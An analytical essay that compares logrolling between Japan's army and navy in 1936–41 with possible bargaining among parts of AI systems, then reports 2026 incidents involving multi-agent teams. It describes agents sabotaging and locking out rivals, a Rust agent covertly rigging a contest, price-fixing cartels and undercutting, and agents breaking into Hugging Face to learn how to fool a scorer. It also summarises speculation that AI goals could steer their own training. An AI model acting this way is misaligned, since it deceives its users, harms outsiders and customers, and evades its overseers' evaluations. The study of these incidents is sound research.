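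Aizawa thinks the navy accepted an alliance with Germany in 1940, after opposing one in 1938 and 1939, because the proposal had changed. The earlier proposal was aimed mainly at the Soviet Union and would have helped the army prepare for a northern war. The 1940 pact was aimed at Britain and the United States, and its supporters hoped to bring the Soviet Union into the group. This suited a southern strategy, and the navy consented on condition that Germany help improve Japan's relations with the Soviet Union. The final text also left Japan free to decide whether to enter a war, which removed the navy's main stated objection.

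This is good evidence against the claim that the navy simply traded its consent for resources. But it does not explain why leaders who still feared the pact's effect on the United States would not say plainly that they might lose the resulting war. Strategy and budget are also hard to separate because, by Aizawa's own account, the southern doctrine had helped to justify naval building. The witnesses of 1946 had reason to blame the army, since the Allies were preparing to try Japan's wartime leaders. Their admission that the navy had wanted more resources is easier to believe because it reflected badly on the navy. The pact was probably a partial exchange, in which the navy accepted a greater risk of war and asked the government to complete preparations for war.

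### Preparing for two wars

In early 1941 Japan's army and navy still disagreed about whether Japan could fight Britain without fighting the United States. They did agree on seeking bases and influence in French Indochina and Thailand by means short of war. In June oil talks with the Dutch East Indies collapsed, and rice deliveries from Indochina fell to half the agreed amount. On 25 June the government decided to put troops in southern Indochina, by force if necessary.

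Germany attacked the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941, and some Japanese army officers wanted to attack it from the east. A conference before the emperor on 2 July decided that Japan would advance in the south and would "not hesitate" to go to war with Britain and the United States. Japan would also prepare secretly for war with the Soviet Union and attack if the German campaign went well.

The services divided the benefits fairly clearly. The army mobilised half a million men for a possible war in the north. The navy obtained a clause barring northern preparations from interfering with readiness against Britain and the United States. *Period of Tension Prior to the Pacific War*, another of the postwar histories, calls this clause "a Navy's reminder" and says it was meant to keep military resources from going north. Two weeks later, Oikawa said he would stay in Konoe's new cabinet only if naval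 preparations received more emphasis.

The army and navy agreed that each could prepare for its own enemy, and they put off choosing which enemy to fight. Yosuke Matsuoka, the foreign minister, had blocked the plan for Indochina by arguing that it was pointless unless the services were ready to seize Singapore. They professed to be ready to fight the United States partly to overcome his objections. Most of their leaders did not expect troops in southern Indochina to provoke the United States.

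Middle-ranking officers strongly influenced these papers. In June 1941 a committee of naval officers, mostly captains and commanders, urged the navy to occupy southern Indochina and resolve to go to war. In September 1940 army units had attacked French forces on the Indochina border, although the army had assured the emperor that it would not use force. Those responsible soon returned to central army posts, so their superiors evidently did not disapprove strongly.

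But senior officers could still refuse such proposals. Shinichi Tanaka, the General Staff's operations chief, wanted to attack the Soviet Union while its forces were busy in the west. Cautious officials in the Army Ministry preferred to wait until the Soviet Far East was almost undefended. That never happened, and in August the army gave up the attack for that year. Pressure from below explains why bold proposals kept arriving, but something else must explain why senior officers accepted the proposals to advance south.

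### The oil embargo

Japanese troops entered southern Indochina in late July, and the United States froze Japan's assets. In practice the freeze stopped American oil from reaching Japan, though it did not formally ban oil sales. Britain and the Dutch East Indies took similar measures. *Shift of Emphasis in National Policy from Political to Military Strategy* describes the embargo as a complete surprise to Japan's leaders, while *Period of Tension Prior to the Pacific War* reports that they had put the chance of an economic break at fifty-fifty or less. If they thought the chance was close to even, they knowingly took a large risk for a few airfields and harbours.

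Japan had enough oil for about two years of peace or a year and a half of war. Teiichi Suzuki, head of the Planning Board, which coordinated the war economy, warned in July that Japan would exhaust its resources if it did nothing. Even if Japan captured the southern oilfields, the margin would be narrow. In October his board estimated that Japan's oil stock of 8.4 million tons would fall to 2.55 million after one year of war and 150,000 after two, then recover slightly in the third.

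Sagan's explanation is strongest here. The navy had named an American embargo as a reason for war a year before the United States imposed one, so its change of position did not require a new concession from the army. Waiting would also have used up Japan's oil while the United States built more ships. A country in this position might choose a dangerous war without any factional bargain.

The army and navy still had to agree on how to fight. In August their staffs considered four plans for conquering Southeast Asia. They quickly rejected a direct attack on the Dutch East Indies, because it would leave strong enemy bases in Malaya and the Philippines behind the Japanese advance. The other three were:

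- The navy preferred to start in the Philippines, an American possession, and move round towards Malaya.
- The army preferred to start in Malaya, a British possession, in the hope of delaying war with the United States.
- The plan they adopted was to attack Malaya and the Philippines at the same time and advance along both routes.

Morton thinks the army and navy chose the double attack because it was the only plan that reconciled their views, even though it dispersed their forces and was hard to coordinate. *Shift of Emphasis*, his source for the four plans, gives military reasons for the choice. The army's plan would leave time to fortify the Philippines, and the navy's would leave time to fortify Malaya. The double attack could therefore have been the best plan as well as the most acceptable one. The army still gave up its hope of delaying war with the United States.

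### Nobody would refuse

At a conference before the emperor on 6 September, Japan's leaders gave diplomacy until early October. If Japan had no prospect of getting its demands met by then, it would decide on war with the United States, Britain and the Netherlands. The Japanese phrase can be translated as "decide to open hostilities", but Konoe did not think it committed him to war, while Hideki Tojo, the army minister, did. The September paper was therefore another evasion, but a more dangerous one because it set a deadline.

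The deadline followed from the oil supply, the weather and the army's wish to finish its southern campaign by spring in case it had to fight the Soviet Union. On 24 September both chiefs of staff demanded a decision by 15 October. On 7 October Osami Nagano, who had succeeded Fushimi as chief of the naval staff, told his army counterpart that he could not support continuing hopeless negotiations past the deadline. The navy was divided, with its chief of staff pressing for a decision that its minister avoided making.

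By this time the talks depended mainly on China. The United States wanted Japanese troops to leave, but Tojo refused because he believed withdrawal would endanger Japan's hold on Manchuria and eventually Korea. At a meeting at Konoe's house on 12 October, Oikawa said Japan must choose between war and a serious attempt at diplomacy, and that the prime minister should decide. Konoe favoured diplomacy and said he could not take responsibility for a war. Tojo replied that Konoe had already agreed to the September decision and that the army could not accept diplomacy without firm grounds for confidence. This account of the meeting comes from minutes by Konoe's own cabinet secretary, and Tojo's later testimony differed on some details.

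Two days later Tojo proposed that the cabinet resign, partly because the navy had still not made clear whether it would fight. According to Konoe's memoirs, Tojo said he would have to reconsider if the navy minister, Oikawa, told him openly that the navy did not want war. This is the best evidence that the navy's silence mattered. Oikawa could have given Konoe a reason to resist the army, but he would have had to admit that the fleet could not do the job it had claimed so much steel and oil for. Tojo may only have wanted to shift the blame, and nobody can know whether he would have withdrawn from China if Oikawa had spoken.

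The cabinet resigned on 16 October, and Tojo became prime minister. The emperor ordered him to review the whole question without regard to the September decision. This was as close as anyone came to overruling the services, but he left the review to the same institutions.

The review lasted from 23 October until the night of 1 November. Shigenori Togo, the foreign minister, and Okinori Kaya, the finance minister, argued against war. Nagano could not promise victory and repeatedly said that the outlook was uncertain from the third year of a war onward. He still insisted that it was better to fight now than later. Shigetaro Shimada, the new navy minister, at first wanted to avoid war but then changed his mind.

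One reason was the Planning Board's hopeful forecast that Japan would lose between 800,000 and a million tons of ships a year and could replace enough of them. Losses exceeded construction by the end of the war's second year. According to army notes in Nobutaka Ike's 1967 translation of the conference records, Shimada asked for a larger steel allocation at the 1 November meeting. Hajime Sugiyama, the army chief of staff, asked whether Shimada would decide for war if he got the steel, and Shimada nodded.

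The exchange shows that the navy used the decision to obtain resources, but not whether it would have refused without them. The minister appears to have openly traded the navy's consent for steel, but he would also have demanded steel if he had already decided that war was unavoidable, since he would need it to fight.

On 5 November the emperor approved a plan to attack in early December unless negotiations succeeded. Japan offered to withdraw most of its troops from China within two years of a peace settlement there, but to keep some in the north and on Hainan for much longer. It also prepared a smaller proposal, under which Japan would move its troops out of southern Indochina and the United States would resume oil sales. The United States accepted neither, and on 1 December Japan's leaders decided on war at a conference before the emperor.

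### How much trading explains

Logrolling explains Japan's preparations for war better than its final decision to fight. The army and navy exchanged support in 1936, and the German alliance was probably also partly a trade between them. They divided the benefits of the July 1941 policy. These bargains gave Japan forces and plans for wars in both the north and the south, and provoked the countries that sold it oil. In July 1940 and September 1941, the two services mostly postponed their disagreements. After the embargo, the shrinking oil supply pushed both towards war, even without further bargains between them.

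The embargo forced Japan to choose between war and decline only if it refused to give way over China. Togo thought Japan could accept slightly milder American terms and that its position would then improve, so at least one leader saw this option at the time. The army could block it, and the navy would not strengthen the case for it by admitting weakness. The forced choice Sagan describes therefore resulted partly from how the two services had shared power. Japan's leaders may still have been right that the United States would demand more after an initial concession.

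Faith in autarky helps explain why the army and navy found the southern advance attractive, but it is a weaker explanation for why they pursued it so recklessly. In September 1940 the Planning Board's president told the Privy Council that Japan relied on Britain and the United States for 1.9 billion of its 2.1 billion yen in annual imports. A government that cared only about supplies would have taken care not to provoke either country until it had secured other sources.

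Japan went beyond overexpansion into a war with the United States that neither service had set out to fight. The army had hoped to delay American entry, and most of the navy's leaders had wanted to avoid it. Either service might still have caused such a war if it had controlled Japan alone. An army government would still have refused to leave China, and a navy government might still have threatened the Dutch oilfields. Both services lost by the war, since Japan's defeat led to their abolition. They had seen the danger. The navy's private estimates were gloomy, and Nagano argued for fighting because he thought waiting would be worse. This looks more like taking a large risk to avoid a loss than expecting an easy win.

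## Which AI systems have parts that could trade

Japan's army and navy could trade support because their aims differed, each controlled something the other needed, and each knew it would have to deal with the other again. To trade, parts of an AI system would likewise need different objectives, something to offer one another, and a reason to keep a promise.

Many modular systems don't even have parts with different objectives. *Insect-inspired modular architectures as inductive biases for reinforcement learning* (2026) describes an agent with four local controllers, which propose movements for stabilising, avoiding, approaching and exploring. An arbiter blends the proposals into one movement. Training adjusts the whole system to reduce a single measure of error, so the controllers do different jobs but have no separate objectives to trade over.

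Four kinds of system are better candidates. Engineers have built two of them, learners with several rewards and teams of language-model agents. The other two, subagents inside a single network and goals that bargain within a single mind, are so far only theoretical.

### Learners with several rewards

A reinforcement learner is a program that learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Many estimate an *action value*, or Q-value, for each action. This is the total reward expected from taking the action now, with later rewards counting for less.

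Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built one learner out of several. Each part has its own reward function and learns its own action values. Before every move, each part reports its value for every possible action to an arbitrator, which adds up the values for each action and takes the action with the highest total.

One advantage is that each part faces a simpler problem. Simpkins and Isbell (2019), in *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of a rabbit that must find food and avoid a wolf on a grid of 25 squares. A single learner has to deal with 15,625 combinations of positions for the rabbit, the food and the wolf. A part that only looks for food has to deal with 625, and so does a part that only avoids the wolf. Suppose the two parts report these invented values:

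| Move | Food part | Wolf part | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 8 | −6 | 2 |
| East | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| West | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The arbitrator sends the rabbit east, a move neither part ranked first. The parts don't have to negotiate this compromise because their reports already show how much each move matters to them. Legislators trade votes partly because a single vote doesn't show how much the issue matters to the person casting it.

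The sum is only as accurate as the reported values. Q-learning, a common method, calculates an action's value by assuming that the learner will also choose every later action. This assumption is false for a part of a larger system, because the arbitrator chooses the actions. Russell and Zimdars showed that training parts this way leads the whole system to choose badly.

*Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) shows how serious the problem can be. Suppose a system can go left to a goal worth 10 to one part, go right to a goal worth 10 to the other, or wait. Reaching either goal ends the run, and each step of delay reduces a reward by a tenth.

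| Action | Part 1 | Part 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go left | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Go right | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Wait | 9 | 9 | 18 |

Each part gives waiting a value of 9 because it assumes that it will get its own goal on the next step. They can't both be right, but the arbitrator adds the two values and waits. The values are the same on the next step, so it waits again, and neither part ever gets its goal.

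Laroche and colleagues call such a state an *attractor*. They compare it to Buridan's ass, which dies because it cannot choose between food and water, but they point out that the cause is different. The ass could save itself by choosing at random, whereas this system prefers to wait. Even if the goals were unequal, worth 10 and 5, waiting would still appear to be worth 13.5. The system may also keep moving without ever reaching a goal.

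The researchers tested this on a game in which a character collects fruit in a maze and avoids two ghosts, with one part for each place where a fruit might be. When a reward one step away counted for 0.9 of an immediate one, the character went straight to the middle of the maze and stayed there until a ghost came close. When it counted for only 0.4, the character collected the fruit almost as well as possible. But parts that discount future rewards this heavily cannot take account of distant fruit, and they did worse when the rewards included random noise.

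A better solution is for each part to learn from what the system actually does. A method called Sarsa does this by updating a part's values using the action the arbitrator took next. In the example, the next action after waiting is more waiting, so each part lowers its value for waiting from 9 to 8.1, then to 7.29. After six revisions the sum has fallen from 18 to about 9.6, and the arbitrator chooses to pursue one of the goals. Russell and Zimdars showed that if every part uses Sarsa, the system learns the best policy for the total reward. Laroche and colleagues proved a similar result for parts that predict the arbitrator's choices, provided that every part can observe everything relevant. Systems are often divided up so that each part has to observe only some of this information. The guarantee does not cover such parts, though they still did well in the maze.

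Neither the misleading reports nor the stall involves a trade, since no part gives up one thing to get another. The stall is still a common loss, because reaching either goal would have left one part better off and the other no worse off. A composite agent can therefore reach an outcome that is bad for all its components without logrolling, so a bad outcome is weak evidence that its components made a deal.

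An arbitrator that adds up accurate values also prevents some harmful deals. In the earlier example of the naval base and the protectorate, it would approve one project and reject the pair, because it would count C's losses in full. But it would ignore any harm the projects did to people whose losses were not reflected in any part's reward.

The sum also depends on the scale of each part's rewards. When Simpkins and Isbell multiplied the wolf part's rewards by ten, as might happen if a different programmer had written that part, the rabbit's performance fell. They cite a proof by Sooraj Bhat and others that no rule for combining the parts' preferences can meet five reasonable conditions at once when there are three or more actions. One condition is that rescaling a part's values should not change the result, and another is that no part should always get its way. Simpkins and Isbell instead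 add an arbitrator that is rewarded for the rabbit's overall success and learns when to let each part decide. Multiplying the wolf part's rewards by ten did not affect this system.

Researchers still build on separate action values. *Strategy Masking* (2025) divides an agent's reward into components and lets a user switch some of them off while the agent makes decisions. *VaDar* (2026) combines the action values of several subgoals, with weights that depend on which ones the agent has completed. In both, a rule outside the parts determines how much each one counts, so a part gains nothing by cooperating with another.

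### Parts that bid for control

Auctions are closer to trade. In *Auction-Based Scheduling* (2023), two independently built policies each get a budget and bid at every step for the right to choose the next action. A policy can bid high when an action is urgent, but its budget stops it from winning every time. *Multi-Player Discrete-Bidding Games; Determinacy, Equilibria, and Complexity* (2026) extends the theory to more than two policies.

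The policies in Shabadi and Mallik's *Auction-Based Online Policy Adaptation for Evolving Objectives* (2026) learn how to bid. One example is a robot that feeds cats in a shelter, with a separate policy for each hungry cat. The policies bid at regular intervals, and the highest bidder controls the robot until the next auction. To discourage exaggeration, the system deducts a penalty from a policy's reward in proportion to its bid. One version penalizes only the winner, and another penalizes every bidder. On a simulated version of the shelter and two Atari games, this design did substantially better than a single policy trained on all the objectives.

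A policy's incentive to win the next auction is its *control gain*, the difference between what it can expect if it wins and what it can expect if it loses. If all the cats are in the same corner, this gain is small, because any winner will take the robot there. Shabadi and Mallik prove that when only the winner pays, the policy with the largest control gain wins in any equilibrium without random bidding, if its lead is large enough and the rules allow high enough bids.

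Each of these policies has something to trade, because it can let another win. Suppose that two policies each have a control gain of 5 in every auction, and that the winner incurs a penalty of half its bid. If they compete, bids may rise to about 9, which leaves the winner a net gain of only 0.5. If they take turns winning, much as firms do when they rig public tenders, one can bid 1 and the other 0, which leaves the winner 4.5.

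Shabadi and Mallik's theorem takes the results of later auctions as given, so it leaves open whether policies could learn to give way now in return for winning later. The policies have no way to propose such an arrangement and would have to learn it by trial and error. Taking turns might do no harm if the objectives were equally urgent. Otherwise it would defeat the purpose of the auction, because the bids would no longer show which cat needed the robot most.

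### Teams of language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model decides what to do next and can use tools such as a web browser or a payment system. Developers often put several agents under an orchestrator, which divides a task, assigns the pieces and combines the results.

Such a team may have only one objective. If a planner, a programmer and a tester work for one client and succeed only when the finished program works, they have different roles but no reason to bargain. Their objectives diverge if the operator scores the programmer by the number of features it finishes and the tester by the number of test reports it files. The programmer then needs the tester's approval, and the tester needs the programmer's help to run its tests quickly. They could trade approval for help, and the client would get a faulty program.

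In other teams, the agents serve different people from the start. In *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues propose building AI from many limited agents instead of one very capable model. They expect some of these agents to have different owners, training data and objectives. They suggest that voting rules, auctions and markets could coordinate the agents, but warn that these institutions bring familiar problems such as collusion.

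These agents can offer one another anything their permissions cover, including information, computing time and approvals. They can also state conditions in ordinary language, which the parts of a reinforcement learner cannot do. One employee's scheduling assistant might give up a meeting room on Monday if a colleague's assistant gives up the same room on Thursday. This is the simplest form of logrolling, and it probably benefits both employees.

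It is harder for agents to make promises that others can rely on. If an operator shuts an agent down at the end of a task, the prospect of future trades gives the agent no reason to keep its word. Even if the agent keeps running, the operator may change its instructions or replace the underlying model, and the new version may not honour the old one's agreements. Agents with lasting memories that work on the same project for months are better able to return favours.

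Agents may not need to trust each other if other software carries out the exchange. An orchestrator could reassign both meeting rooms in one step, or a payment system could release money only on delivery. Hyland and colleagues want each agent to have a contract specifying what it may receive, which tools it may use and what it must report. They also want records that people can audit. Narrow permissions would leave agents with less to trade, but if agents could read the records, they could check whether a partner had delivered what it had agreed to.

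An orchestrator could be the referee that Wilhelmine Germany lacked if it checks the combined effect of what the agents do. If it only checks whether each agent has completed its own assignment, it will miss harms that arise when two assignments go ahead together. Hyland and colleagues warn against giving an orchestrator unrestricted access, because that would recreate the single powerful system they want to avoid. An orchestrator with limited access is safer in that respect, but it may not know enough to recognise a harmful combination.

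### Subagents inside one network

The boundaries between agents in a team are easy to see. Some researchers think a single neural network may also contain subagents. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2026) offers a mathematical account of how these might combine.

They represent an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes, such as the possible next words in a text. The agent favours an outcome more strongly when it gives that outcome a higher probability. This is an unusual way to describe a goal, but it fits language models, which developers train largely by rewarding them for giving a high probability to the text that comes next.

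Several agents combine by *logarithmic pooling*. For each outcome, we raise every member's probability to the power of that member's weight, multiply the results, and rescale so that the probabilities of all outcomes add up to 1. With two equally weighted members, this gives

*P*(*o*) = √(*P*₁(*o*) × *P*₂(*o*)) / *Z*,

where *o* is an outcome and *Z* does the rescaling. Lee and colleagues chose this rule because many networks calculate a score for each outcome and then convert the scores into probabilities. If several parts of a network each contribute to the scores, adding their contributions is the same as pooling their probabilities in this way.

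A member's welfare from an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome. It benefits from joining if its average welfare is higher when the pool determines the outcome than when its own distribution does. In an invented example with three outcomes, both members benefit:

| Outcome | Member 1 | Member 2 | Pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90% | 90% | 93.75% |
| Y | 9% | 1% | 3.125% |
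| Z | 1% | 9% | 3.125% |

With natural logarithms, each member's average welfare rises from −0.358 to −0.318. Each member's second choice becomes less likely, but the higher chance of their shared first choice outweighs this loss.

Lee and colleagues give a formula for the change in a member's welfare:

gain = *H*(*Pᵢ*) − *H*(*P*) − *KL*(*P*‖*Pᵢ*).

*H* measures how spread out a distribution is, and *KL* measures how far the pool departs from the member's own distribution. *KL* is never negative, so a member can gain only if the pool is more concentrated than the member's own distribution. Averaging, or *linear pooling*, can therefore never benefit every member, because an average of several distributions is at least as spread out as the most concentrated of them.

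With only two outcomes, logarithmic pooling cannot benefit both members either. If one member favours an outcome at 90 per cent and the other at 60 per cent, the pooled probability lies between the two, so the first member loses. Lee and colleagues prove that with three or more outcomes, there are groups of any size in which everyone gains. They also prove that some groups cannot achieve this, whatever weights they use.

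This condition is stricter than the one for a political bargain, because Lee and colleagues compare membership with sole control, where the member's own distribution determines everything. In the base and protectorate example, A accepts a deal worth less to it than sole control because the realistic alternative is getting nothing. A would therefore fail their test, and so would most factions in Snyder's coalitions, which settled for less than they would have chosen alone. The theory describes groups whose members already agree about many things, while logrolling is most useful to members who don't.

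Two further results bear on whether subagents are real. Any distribution that gives every outcome some chance can be split into any number of distinct subagents that pool to produce it. Finding one such decomposition of a language model is therefore no evidence that the model works that way, because many others would fit equally well. Also, when a subagent with parts of its own gains from joining a group, some of those parts may not benefit, just as a department can lose from a coalition that helps its ministry.

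Lee and colleagues also apply the theory to the *Waluigi effect*, the claim that training a model to have a good character can make the opposite character easier to bring out. (Waluigi is Luigi's villainous counterpart in Nintendo's Mario games.) They prove that, under certain conditions, if training strengthens a benevolent component while keeping the model's overall behaviour close to what it was, an opposing component must also gain weight. This follows from the limit on how far the whole model may change, not from a deal between the components, though it may look like one.

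The paper states that a "persona" in its theory need not correspond to anything identifiable inside a trained model. The theory does not include offers or promises, because fixed weights determine how the members combine. It shows when certain combinations could benefit their members, but not whether anything inside a network could negotiate one.

### Goals that bargain

Richard Ngo, who co-wrote the paper, had earlier made a bolder proposal in his 2024 essay *Coalitional agency*. He was responding to the idea that AI systems will simplify their goals as they become more intelligent, until they pursue a single goal that may have no value to humans. He suggests that a mind's existing goals might resist this simplification, and that we can think of them as subagents that protect their own interests.

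His proposal assumes that goals act as subagents aware of their situation, and that they bargain with a higher-level goal of making the whole set of goals more systematic. It also assumes that outside incentives do not control the agent but do affect how much bargaining power each goal has and how easily the goals can make binding agreements. A relatively unsophisticated goal might then keep its influence because it secured a place early, just as childhood ambitions can still affect an adult.

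Of the four cases, only this one includes bargaining in its basic description. One goal could offer another some influence over later decisions in return for support now. Ngo suggests that bargaining might also affect how the goals develop, because an AI system could influence its own training by selecting the data, choosing which behaviours to try, or persuading the people in charge. He also suggests that a goal aligned with human interests might gain power inside the system because it could warn people about the other goals, even if it never did.

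Ngo recognises that promises are the weak point of his proposal, since no court enforces an agreement between a mind's present goals and its future ones. A later version of the agent may find an old commitment burdensome and based on a mistake, while the earlier version was too limited to predict whether the later one would keep it. He tentatively answers that an agent that breaks its past self's commitments gives its future self a reason to do the same, so agents might settle on a general practice of keeping them. He does not claim to have shown that they would, and he calls the whole proposal "speculative and vague".

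Ngo's examples of coalitional agents include people, companies and countries such as the United States, which began as a coalition of states. One reader added the Persian and Roman empires as evidence that successful coalitions are lenient, since they often respected local religions and customs. Another replied, "if you surrendered!" The first reader's argument does have a gap, because an agent may be very good at keeping bargains among its own parts and still treat outsiders badly, as the states in Snyder's theory did.

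### Whether the parts are agents

Critics object that "a group of agents" is a poor description of a mind. This description has been popular among computer scientists since Marvin Minsky's *The Society of Mind* (1986), but much less so among neuroscientists. A brain has parts that do different things, and so will an advanced AI system. But on this view, calling a part that recognises faces or stores memories an agent explains nothing, because the part has no aims of its own.

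In the dialogue *Hierarchical Agency: A Missing Piece in AI Alignment* (2024), Jan Kulveit follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett in treating something as an agent when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. By this test, a system has agents at two levels when this is true of both the whole and its parts. Kulveit also argued that researchers lacked a good mathematical theory of such systems. Ngo finds it hard to describe people's inner conflicts without treating the sides as somewhat aware of their situation. He thinks this assumption is plausible for high-level parts of an AI system, such as broad worldviews, and less plausible for lower-level ones.

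The critics are more convincing about present networks, partly because of what Lee and colleagues proved. If any model can be divided into subagents in countless ways, the possibility of such a division is very weak evidence that the subagents are real. Kulveit's test is the right one, but someone still has to show that describing a network as subagents predicts something that a simpler description does not.

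Logrolling would provide such a prediction. Suppose an AI system supports two unrelated measures. If it weighs each on its merits, withdrawing one should not affect its support for the other. If one component backs the second measure only in return for help with the first, that support should disappear when the first is withdrawn. Researchers would have to choose unrelated measures, since a single agent that gave up on colonies might also lose interest in ships. Finding that support disappears in this way would be much better evidence of trading components than a mathematical decomposition would be.

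The objection is weak for systems that engineers have deliberately divided. The parts of a divided reinforcement learner have separate reward functions, and language-model agents that serve different customers have separate instructions. Of the four kinds of system, teams of agents most resemble the political case.

| Kind of system | Different objectives? | Something to offer? | Can a promise hold? |
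|---|---|---|---|
| Learners with several rewards | Yes, by design | Not if an arbitrator adds up values; in an auction, a part can let another win | Not explicitly, though repeated auctions might reward turn-taking |
| Teams of language-model agents | Sometimes, if they serve different people or their operator scores them separately | Yes: information, computing time, approvals and anything else their permissions cover | Yes, if they keep records and expect to meet again, or if other software carries out the exchange |
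| Subagents inside one network | Only by assumption, since many decompositions fit the same network | Not in the theory, where fixed weights combine the members | Not in the theory |
| Goals that bargain | Assumed | Assumed, for example influence over later decisions | Unresolved; Ngo hopes that agents will learn to honour their past commitments |

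## What groups of AI agents have done

Teams of language-model agents are the AI systems that most resemble a governing coalition, and in 2026 researchers published detailed records of how some of these teams behaved. An episode counts as logrolling in Snyder's sense if the agents have different objectives, each supports something it would otherwise oppose in return for support, and outsiders bear part of the burden.

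Harm to outsiders is weak evidence of logrolling by itself, because groups that don't bargain could do as much damage. Agents that share an objective can cooperate without trading favours, and an agent can copy its neighbours and get nothing in return. The exchange is the hardest condition to check, because it depends on what each agent would have done without the other's help. Researchers have an advantage here over historians of the Japanese navy, because language-model agents often write out their reasoning before they act and developers can save it, although the stated reasons may not be the real ones.

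### Three agents and one program

*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026), by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes an experiment in which agents had incompatible instructions. Three copies of the same model each had their own computer and instructions to rewrite the same program, which ran on a fourth computer. Each had to use a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. The researchers let them work for four hours and ran 120 episodes with each model.

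The agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and they fought by stopping each other's programs, locking each other out of the shared computer and disguising their own software as someone else's. Anthropic says this happened consistently with every model, but gives no rate. In some runs one agent locked out the rest, and in others all but one gave up, the agents agreed to a truce, or time ran out while they were still fighting.

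With Claude Mythos 5, one of the more capable models, 98 per cent of the 120 runs ended in a truce. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Better models were not simply more peaceful, because agents using the Mythos models often locked the others out first and negotiated afterwards. Some of the truces therefore began as victories that the winner later reversed.

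These agents had different objectives, but they sabotaged each other instead of supporting each other's objectives. In many of the truces, the agents didn't bargain over the program. They apologised, removed their malicious code, explained that their instructions conflicted and asked for a human to intervene.

In several Mythos 5 episodes, however, the agents settled the matter themselves by holding a contest to see which of the three languages performed best. The losers handed over the program and dropped their own users' instructions. The agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and reminded itself not to let the others notice. The users who had asked for the other two languages had no say in this deal.

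The contest was also an exchange of a sort, since each agent agreed to accept defeat if the others would do the same. In Fearon's example, Mafia families used lotteries in a similar way to share out construction contracts. But logrolling needs at least two measures, and the agents had only one question to settle, with only one possible winner. They might have logrolled by keeping all three versions running. That would have carried out every user's instructions, but left the program's owner with a total amount of maintenance that no user had asked for. The contest instead cut the three versions down to one. Even the losing agents' users may have been better off than if an endless fight had left the program unusable.

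### Fixing prices

Anthropic's researchers also had three to eight agents compete to sell goods. All paid the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately, and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices. When they could not send messages, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public list. The agreed minimums are strong evidence of collusion, but the matching prices are weaker evidence because honest competitors also match each other. The more important measure is how far the price stays above cost.

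Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models, has seen similar behaviour in a longer simulation. Its Vending-Bench 2 gives a model $500 and a simulated year to run a vending-machine business. In a version called Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another. Each tries to finish with as much money as possible. According to Futurism, Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel there to fix prices.

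How often this happens varies by model. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 still took part in price cartels, though less than earlier models had. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, says the behaviour disappeared from Opus 4.8 after Anthropic dropped training in running businesses and in resisting hostile agents. Andon Labs ran the simulation, so its more cautious account is the better evidence. The behaviour returned with a later model, Claude Fable 5. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Fable 5 competed against Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5 and was the only one of the three to propose fixing prices. It also formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of Andon Labs' other business simulations.

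In July 2026 the Arena included GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI, Claude Opus 5 from Anthropic and Kimi K3 from Moonshot AI. The models knew that their rivals were AI systems, but human pseudonyms hid which model ran which machine. All three bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. According to TechCrunch's account, quoted in Reece (2026), Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, and when the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14.

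An invented example shows how a one-cent price cut could raise profit. Customers buy 300 bottles a day and always choose the cheapest machine. When all three machines charge $2.15, each sells 100 bottles and makes $65 a day. If one charges $2.14, it sells all 300 and makes $192 a day until the others respond.

A cartel meets all three conditions if we read them loosely. Each seller wants its own profit and gives up price cuts in return for the same restraint from its rivals, and customers (simulated ones, in this case) pay more. But the sellers trade like for like on a single issue, and all of them want higher prices, so none has to support a project it dislikes. The agreed price also isn't higher than the members want, since each seller would be glad to see its rivals charge even more. Cartels are therefore good evidence that agents can make deals at outsiders' expense, but they provide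 little evidence about compounding.

Fable 5 also planned to supply a competitor with stock until the competitor depended on it, and then to dictate the competitor's prices. This is closer to a trade across issues, because the competitor would have gained a supplier and lost control of its pricing. But Fable 5 wanted power over a rival rather than a partner whose aims it would support.

### The attack on Hugging Face

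In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been measuring the agents' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into a program using one specified flaw.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for a total of six days to study what the agents had done and why. METR published the findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack. About 95 per cent were copies of a single research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and nearly all the others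 were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Each agent had its own task, so their objectives nominally differed, but many of the tasks were impossible. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs cannot be broken into through the specified flaw. Agents stuck on such tasks all wanted a general method of fooling the automated scorer, and one agent's success would have helped the rest. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for information about how the scorer worked.

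The agents also attacked because they believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers. METR understands that OpenAI was not running any such check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking Hugging Face. As in Snyder's theory, a false belief made an attack on an outsider look necessary. But strategic myths spread because they serve the groups that promote them, while this belief served nobody and came from a published paper about ExploitGym.

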